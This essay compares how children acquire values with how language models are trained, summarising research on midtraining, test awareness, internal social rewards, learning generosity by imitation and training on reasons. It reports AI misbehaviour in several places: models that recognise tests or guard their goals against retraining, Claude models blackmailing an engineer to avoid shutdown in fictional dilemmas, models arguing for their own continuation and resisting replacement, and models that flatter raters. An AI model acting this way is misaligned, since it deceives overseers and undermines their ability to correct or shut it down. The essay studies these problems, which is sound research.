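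When fine-tuning examples fit two motives equally well, as with honesty and flattery, earlier training can also decide which one a model learns. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), models chose which of five ships to send on a trading run. Before fine-tuning, one model was trained on documents about dispatchers who followed a seven-rule charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximised profit. The researchers then fine-tuned both on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive favoured the same ship. When the two motives later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

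The charter's influence was easy to undo. When 164 of the examples, or 2%, clearly favoured profit over the charter, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The other examples fitted both motives, so all the evidence that could separate them favoured profit. A sensible child might have drawn the same conclusion, so this isn't necessarily a fault in the learner. But real training data contains mistakes, and a developer can't count on earlier reading to outweigh them.

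The charter-trained models also had trouble with rules they had only read about. When fine-tuning demonstrated five of the seven rules, the larger model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Baines and colleagues also trained a model with rewards instead of examples to imitate. While reasoning, this model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the more profitable ship.

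### Children answer back

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks parents have always faced a version of the alignment problem. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, she describes their task as raising independent people who share their values but can change or reject them. Each generation lives in a slightly different world from the last, so it needs some freedom to invent new norms. On this view, a daughter who rejects one of her mother's rules may be doing what childhood prepared her to do. Carers pass on what earlier generations learned and give children a safe place to experiment.

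Gopnik (2023), in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, doubts that the usual picture of morality as a bargain between independent people fits the relationship between a carer and a child. She points out that the two are unequal from the start, and that a good carer comes to treat the child's interests as partly her own. Looking after someone also changes the carer. Fathers and grandparents who actively care for a baby undergo physiological changes like those in mothers, and Gopnik argues that people come to love those they care for by caring for them.

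Children also influence the rules. The mothers in Dahl's study gave in more often over inconvenience than over harm, so a toddler who protests about everything could learn which rules are negotiable.

A model can argue with a user, but its objections don't enter the formula that updates it during fine-tuning. Developers therefore lose a source of information that parents have, because a child's complaint sometimes reveals that a rule is unfair or doesn't fit the case. They could recover some of it by asking a model to criticise its instructions before training it to follow them. The model also has no particular person to please. In Christian's description, RLHF teaches it to give the response that a focus group would approve of most.

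Developers also have good reason not to let a model bargain too freely, since a model that learns to flatter its raters already influences its trainers in an unwelcome way. Gopnik's hope that the young will revise their elders' values is also riskier for AI. A daughter who revises her parents' values still has the social drives that most people share, and she has to live among people who can object. We have no such grounds for trusting the values a model might choose for itself. A developer might want a model to question a particular rule without wanting it to replace the values behind the rule.

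In a 2024 interview, *How to Raise Your Artificial Intelligence*, Gopnik called caregiving a metaphor for our relationship with AI and said we are nowhere near raising AI systems as if they were human. In her column, she proposes that if truly autonomous systems ever exist, people will have to care for them and help them form their own goals. This proposal is not evidence that care would work on a language model.

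### When the learner can recognise a test

Kochanska tested whether children had adopted a rule about forbidden toys by having their mothers leave the room. Developers find it harder to test a model without it detecting the test. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported signs that some of their models can tell when they are being tested.

A capable model that has read about AI safety could easily guess the purpose of some tests. For example, Tice and colleagues asked models how they would design the training of their successors. A model could give its successor the goals its developers specified, or secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own goals.

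Good test results are less informative when a model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model does something harmful in one out of every 50 situations it believes are real, and never when it recognises a test. In 1,000 tests, the developer would expect to see about 20 harmful acts if the model recognised none of the tests, but only about one if it recognised 95% of them.

Awareness of training could be worse, because it might protect bad tendencies from correction. Jose and Stastny cite research on models that guard their goals against retraining. In the update formula, if all the answers a model gives in training earn the same high reward, *r* − *b* is zero and no weight changes. A model that behaved well only during training could therefore keep its other tendencies. A child can also obey until she leaves home, but she would have to keep pretending for years in front of people who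 know her well and see her tired and angry.

Developers can respond by making their tests look like ordinary work, for example by basing them on records of real use. They can also search the model's internal activity for signs that it classifies a situation as a test.

Results can also mislead when awareness plays no part. When Baines and colleagues questioned the model that had switched to profit, it knew the charter and endorsed it about as often as the model that still followed the charter. Watching the models choose ships revealed the difference, which conversation alone would not have done. A developer can avoid this mistake by testing what a model does as well as what it says.

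### Power and later learning

Children have little power while they are learning how to use it. According to Gopnik, chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by the age of seven, while people in foraging societies can't support themselves until they are at least fifteen. During those years, children's mistakes are mostly small enough for others to correct. Children also grow up alongside other children, who can hit back or refuse to play with them. Even as adults, they are about as strong and clever as many of the people around them, so a society can usually cope if one of them turns out badly.

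A model can gain influence much faster than a child can. A developer can release it to millions of people in one day, and every copy has the same faults. Developers can slow this by giving a model access to money, private data or important machinery only in stages, much as parents do with children. But if a system becomes much more capable than people, it will no longer have human equals to keep it in check.

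Pope and Belrose think developers can deal with this by using each generation of controllable AI to help control the next. If every generation reliably wants to help, this could continue for a long time. If a generation behaves well only because people are watching it closely, it could still do useful work, but its developers could not rely on it to supervise a successor whose work was too difficult for them to check.

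A child also keeps learning after her parents stop teaching her, and Byrnes thinks this can undo many childhood lessons. Today's language models mostly keep the same weights until their developers train them again, so a conversation can't gradually change their character in this way. This makes the models easier to supervise than grown children.

Byrnes doesn't expect this advantage to last. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, he points out that human brains change as they think. Someone who thinks about a hard scientific question for ten minutes spends the last five building on what she worked out in the first five, and her brain is permanently different afterwards. He expects the most powerful AI systems to learn like this too. If so, a system would already have changed since its developer tested it, even if it had only read a newspaper.

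That example overstates the problem, because a newspaper rarely changes anyone's character. Developers could also let a copy of the system learn in many settings and then test it again. This would work better for changes that happen over days than for those that take years. Companies will probably want AI systems that can learn a new profession on the job, and a short trial might not show how years of such work would affect the systems' values.

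### What developers can do and parents cannot

Developers can train copies of one model in different ways and compare them. Jose and Stastny repeated their training four or five times for each condition, so they could check that the effect of the documents was larger than the chance differences between runs. Nobody can see how the same child would have turned out with a stricter mother, so Kochanska could not be sure how far warm relationships cause children to develop a conscience.

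Such experiments can take a lot of computing, and their results don't always carry over to other models. Each model that Tice and colleagues trained from scratch took about 20,000 hours on an advanced AI chip. Baines and colleagues found that reading about the charter made no difference to their smallest model, however much it read. Telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable worked for Jose and Stastny, but they cite another team that saw no measurable benefit in the models it tested. A developer may therefore have to repeat an important experiment on each new model.

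Pope and Belrose also argue that the way training changes weights would tend to remove a secret plan to kill people, because the weights that supported the plan could do something more useful. Byrnes objects that people can keep a secret desire for years, through millions of thoughts, without losing it. He guesses that this is because brains have a cruder way of changing desires, so his example may not apply to language models. But the update formula suggests that Pope and Belrose's argument has a limit even for language models. If a weight has no effect on any answer in training, *g* is zero and the reward doesn't change it, so training would remove the plan only if changing the weights that support it could improve some answer.

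Developers can also look at the weights directly, but understanding them is much harder. Byrnes says it might take decades of work to satisfactorily explain why a model wrote "apple" instead of "banana", whereas an aeroplane's designers could quickly explain why it tilts to the left. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* similarly argues that access to the weights is a reason for hope, but that slow progress in understanding them undermines that hope.

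Even a partial understanding of a model can be useful. OpenAI's researchers found the features behind GPT-4o's villainous answers and weakened them without explaining everything else the model did. Parents can't do anything comparable with a child. But the researchers already had examples of the bad behaviour, so they knew what to look for. A fault that no test had yet revealed would be much harder to find.

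## What happens when machines are taught the way children are?

Ordinary fine-tuning borrows little from how children learn, but some researchers have deliberately copied parts of the process. They have built machines that keep rewarding themselves after a caregiver leaves, that pick up generosity by watching people, or that learn the reasons behind a rule. These methods have mostly worked, at least on a small scale. But none of the researchers had to make a machine care about its teachers, because they could choose what the training rewarded.

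### After the caregiver leaves

A learner that behaves well only for praise has no reason to continue once the praise stops. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, demonstrated this with a simple learner that moves around a grid of 25 squares. A simulated caregiver gives it 0.4 points whenever it reaches a green square, and it loses 0.045 points for each step forward. A trip of four steps therefore gains it 0.22 points while the caregiver is there, but loses it 0.18 points afterwards. After 6,000 rounds with the caregiver, the learner had become good at finding the green square. When the caregiver left, the learner kept adjusting to its rewards and soon stopped going there.

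Children don't forget everything they have learned as soon as their parents leave the room. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner propose that a child builds an internal model of her parents' reactions, which rewards her when they are away. They gave their learner such a model and called it an internal social reward. While the caregiver is present, the model learns to predict how much reward each action will bring in each situation. The learner's total reward at every step is

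*E* + *P* × *S* + (1 − *P*) × *I*,

where *E* is the reward from the environment (here, the cost of moving), *S* is the caregiver's reward and *I* is the reward that the internal model predicts. *P* is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise, so the predicted rewards take over when the real ones stop.

With this addition, the learner kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. It could also learn new things alone. After training on grids with one obstacle, it practised on grids with five, guided only by its internal reward. It then did better than a copy that had stopped learning, and not measurably worse than a copy with a real caregiver. This was possible because Millidge's claim that judging is easier than acting holds in this small world. The internal model only has to recognise that reaching the square is good, while the learner has to find a way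 there.

In another version, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a different player reached the green square. A boulder always blocked that player's path, and the learner learned to carry it out of the way. After the caregiver left, the learner kept helping in new grids only if it had an internal social reward.

The method fails if the caregiver leaves too early. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal model on a twelfth of the usual data, the learner began walking in loops that the model wrongly scored as good. The learner's internal reward rose while it reached the green square less and less often. In their main experiment, each doubling of the caregiver's feedback cut the model's error to about a tenth. If that pattern holds throughout, a twelfth of the data would make the error thousands of times larger. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a child is ready for independence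 when further feedback would improve her internal model too little to justify her parents' effort.

The caregiver in these experiments rewards only the final outcome. If the caregiver had praised the learner for lifting the boulder, the learner would have come to value moving boulders for its own sake, because it cannot work out what the praise was for. More importantly, the formula counts the caregiver's reward as the learner's own from the start, so the learner resembles a child who already wants to please her parents.

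A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so it can't unlearn good behaviour just because nobody is rating it. But developers often train models further, and this may undo the behaviour. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) took a model that had learned the outlook in a written specification through fine-tuning, and fine-tuned it again on harmless, unrelated data. The second fine-tuning could erase the first one's effect on the model's behaviour while leaving its abilities intact. The first one's effect lasted better if the model had also been trained on documents about the specification, or if the first fine-tuning had included some of the model's own ordinary answers.

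### Learning generosity by watching

Children also learn from how people treat each other, even when nobody is correcting them. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a machine could pick up a community's generosity in the same way. In the study, 300 American adults, 190 identifying as White and 110 as Latino, played a cooking game. Each participant had 60 seconds to make onion soup in one half of a kitchen, close to a supply of onions. The player in the other half had to walk much further for onions and kept calling for help. Participants could leave an onion on a counter between the two halves, but this took time away from their own soup. Participants did not know the other player was a computer program.

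In the first round, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants gave away 0.14. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain people's behaviour. The method starts with an estimate of what the players find rewarding, trains an artificial agent to pursue those rewards, and compares the agent's movements with the players'. It then adjusts the estimate to reduce the difference, and repeats the process many times. The data were 2,958 recordings of a participant carrying an onion, 476 of which ended with the participant giving it away.

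The agent that learned from Latino participants valued sharing more than the one that learned from White participants, and this held in six kitchens with new layouts. As a harder test, Oliveira and colleagues put the agents in a game about money. At each of 100 steps, an agent could keep its savings or give one unit to a poorer agent, and both faced unpredictable expenses. The agent that had learned from Latino participants gave more often.

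This resembles a child who learns to share toys and then shares her sweets, except that the researchers did the most difficult part themselves. They decided that an onion in the pot was like having money, and that an onion in the other player's hands was like the other agent having money. Then they carried over the values from the cooking game. If having money oneself was worth 1, the other agent having money was worth 0.27 to the first agent and 0.08 to the second, so the first predictably gave more. The researchers didn't ask people to play the money game, so nobody knows whether the two groups would differ in the same way.

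The difference between the groups may not be purely cultural either. Women made up 78% of the White participants but 52% of the Latino ones, and gender also seemed to affect how people played. The gap between the averages was less than half the standard deviation within either group, so many White participants must have shared more than many Latino ones. An AI system that learned only the average would often be wrong about individuals. Oliveira and colleagues warn that it could also learn a community's prejudices.

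In Kleiman-Weiner's earlier model of moral learning, a simulated child needed some attachment to other people before she adopted their values. These agents needed no attachment, because the researchers gave them the rewards inferred from people's behaviour as their own.

### Which wrongs are alike?

A mother who tells her son off for stealing sweets hopes he will also learn not to steal money. He can apply the lesson to money only if the two acts seem similar to him. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) asked whether a machine that judges similarity as people do can learn human values faster and do less harm while learning.

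Their mathematical analysis includes a simple case in which a learner knows the scores of two acts and has to estimate the score of a third:

estimate = *s* × (first score + second score) / (1 + *t*).

Here *s* is how similar the new act seems to each of the other two, and *t* is how similar those two seem to each other. Suppose stealing sweets scores −2, snatching a toy scores −1, and *t* is 0.5. If stealing money seems quite similar to both (*s* = 0.75), the learner estimates its score at −1.5. A learner that sees little similarity (*s* = 0.25) estimates −0.5 and is more likely to try it.

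To test the idea, Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was, from 0 to 100, and how similar the actions were. A simple learning program then made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions and received roughly the human rating of each action it chose. It used a language model's similarity judgements to generalise from one action to another. The researchers repeated this with about 20 language models.

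The more closely a model's similarity judgements matched people's, the higher the program's average rating was and the fewer immoral actions it took while learning. It also chose better among the other 25 actions, on which it had received no feedback. The results were much the same for other qualities, including honesty and fairness, but not for difficulty, perhaps because how difficult an action is depends so much on the person. In simulations, a learner whose similarity judgements differed too much from its teacher's did worse than one that didn't use similarity.

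This supports the premise that a learner who understands people learns more from a little correction. The experiment didn't address motivation, because the program always tried to get high ratings. It also reduced morality to one number per action, based on the opinions of English-speaking internet users in the United States.

Later research is mixed on whether language models are becoming more human-like in this respect. Machidon and colleagues found close agreement with people's verdicts, but Kirgis found larger differences in more capable models.

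### Teaching the reasons

Parents can also explain why an act is wrong, which Hoffman thought was the best way to teach moral motives. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to train it on reasons. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which explains why Claude should act in certain ways instead of only listing principles. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) reported experiments comparing training on reasons with training on good behaviour alone.

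Earlier Claude models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples, then measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Examples used for fine-tuning | Amount of text, in tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
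| None | – | 22% |
| The model behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| The model advises people about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice examples, a user has a reasonable goal that would be easier to reach by breaking a rule, and the model gives thoughtful advice. The most striking result is that the model behaved better when it had to act, even though it never faces a dilemma of its own in those examples. It also did best on a broader test of misbehaviour, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass one kind of test.

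When a parent explains a rule, the child has to take in the explanation, whereas this training teaches the model to produce the explanation. It is as if a girl practised saying why she shouldn't hit her brother.

It is also hard to separate the effect of reasons from the effect of better answers in general. As the last step in preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the rate of misaligned choices was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewriting could have improved the answers in many ways besides their reasoning.

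A simpler experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy gives another reason for caution. They trained a small model to put its final answers to maths problems in a box. It then boxed only about 10% of its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas. When each training answer began by stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. But an irrelevant sentence, which only mentioned that the question came from a larger set, also raised it to 62.5%. The researchers can't explain this. Some of the benefit of training on reasons may therefore not depend on what the reasons are.

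Training on reasons can spread bad lessons too. De la Fuente and Conmy also trained models on answers that favoured keeping the model in operation. In new situations, the models resisted shutdown and replacement most when those answers had argued explicitly that the model's own continued existence mattered. One such model, acting as a university help-desk assistant, kept recommending that it stay available during a change of systems, although the user only wanted a short note about an incident.

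Kutasov and colleagues also had models read documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well. The stories describe what the characters think and feel, so a model can learn why they act as they do. Reading a large collection of these texts reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefits of reading about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so the experiment did not show whether the benefits would survive rewards that favour misconduct. The researchers don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encourages cheating.

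A model that gives a good reason may not be acting on it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes three models that learned rules about what to prefer, such as American products, but with different motivations. When asked to explain their choices, the model that had learned to follow the rules because they were in its constitution cited the constitution. The model that had learned to care about benefits to America mentioned things like American money and jobs. The model that had learned only the rules mostly gave other reasons, such as how well a cheese melts. Training can evidently determine which reason a model gives. To test whether the reason also guides its choices, researchers could offer the model that mentioned jobs an American product that would put Americans out of work. If it cared about the jobs, it should turn the product down.

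### Drives first, then upbringing

Some researchers want to start earlier, by giving a machine the drives that make children respond to other people. In 2017, David Jilk and colleagues discussed how to do this for an AI modelled on the human brain. Designers would work out how human social drives function and install them, and then people would raise the machine in a loving family. Jilk's team thought these drives might be essential to the machine's intelligence as well as its good conduct. Jilk's *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself* (2022) also calls for a thoroughly human-like machine that people rear much like a child.

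Installing the drives first would answer Yudkowsky's objection that a loving family can't help a machine that isn't built to respond to love. But one person who co-wrote the 2017 proposal no longer thinks this would be enough, and doubts that an AI would really have human social drives, because they are so hard to copy. Even if it did, the drives wouldn't guarantee good behaviour outside the social setting that usually keeps people in check, since people with normal drives have taken part in genocide and slavery.

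In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers what an AI should find rewarding if someone discovers how to build one that learns like a human brain. He would start with sympathy, which makes other people's happiness pleasant and their suffering unpleasant. With only this drive, a powerful machine might strap everyone to a table and keep them permanently drugged. He would therefore add Approval Reward, the drive he thinks lies behind pride and shame, hoping the machine would take pride in respecting people's wishes. He would prefer to leave out spite, but he suspects that it shares a brain circuit with compassion, so removing it might damage compassion too.

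Even with these drives, a machine might sympathise with teddy bears or fail to sympathise with people. It might also be honest only when it could get caught lying, and a very powerful machine might be sure of getting away with a lie. After weighing both sides, Byrnes concludes that such a machine could still take pride in its own honesty, but only under the right conditions.

Byrnes distinguishes two ways such pride can develop. A girl might become proud of knowing everything about Disney princesses because the older children at school admire that, or because she loves the films. Byrnes distrusts the first route for AI. Seeming honest is enough to win approval, so a machine that wants someone's approval would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest. He prefers the second route, in which a machine that dislikes confusion and enjoys understanding things comes to take pride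 in finding and sharing the truth. People could then ask the machine how to protect the world from dangerous AI. Although this is his favourite plan, he expects it to fail.

The main obstacle to all such proposals is that nobody knows how to write the drives down. In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's grid, the caregiver's approval reached the learner as a number, so one term in a formula could make it rewarding. A brain instead has to work out from faces, voices and memories that someone is pleased, and then turn that into a reward. But Pope and Turner argued that genes can't specify in advance where a brain will store the concept of death, and the same is true of the concept of being pleased.

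Byrnes has sketched how the human brain might solve this problem. To copy the solution, designers would have to find and label a machine's own concepts of human feelings, make sure it uses them when it thinks about people, and attach suitable rewards to them. He thinks a detailed model of human emotions would help with the labelling, but no such model exists, and he doesn't know how to get one soon.
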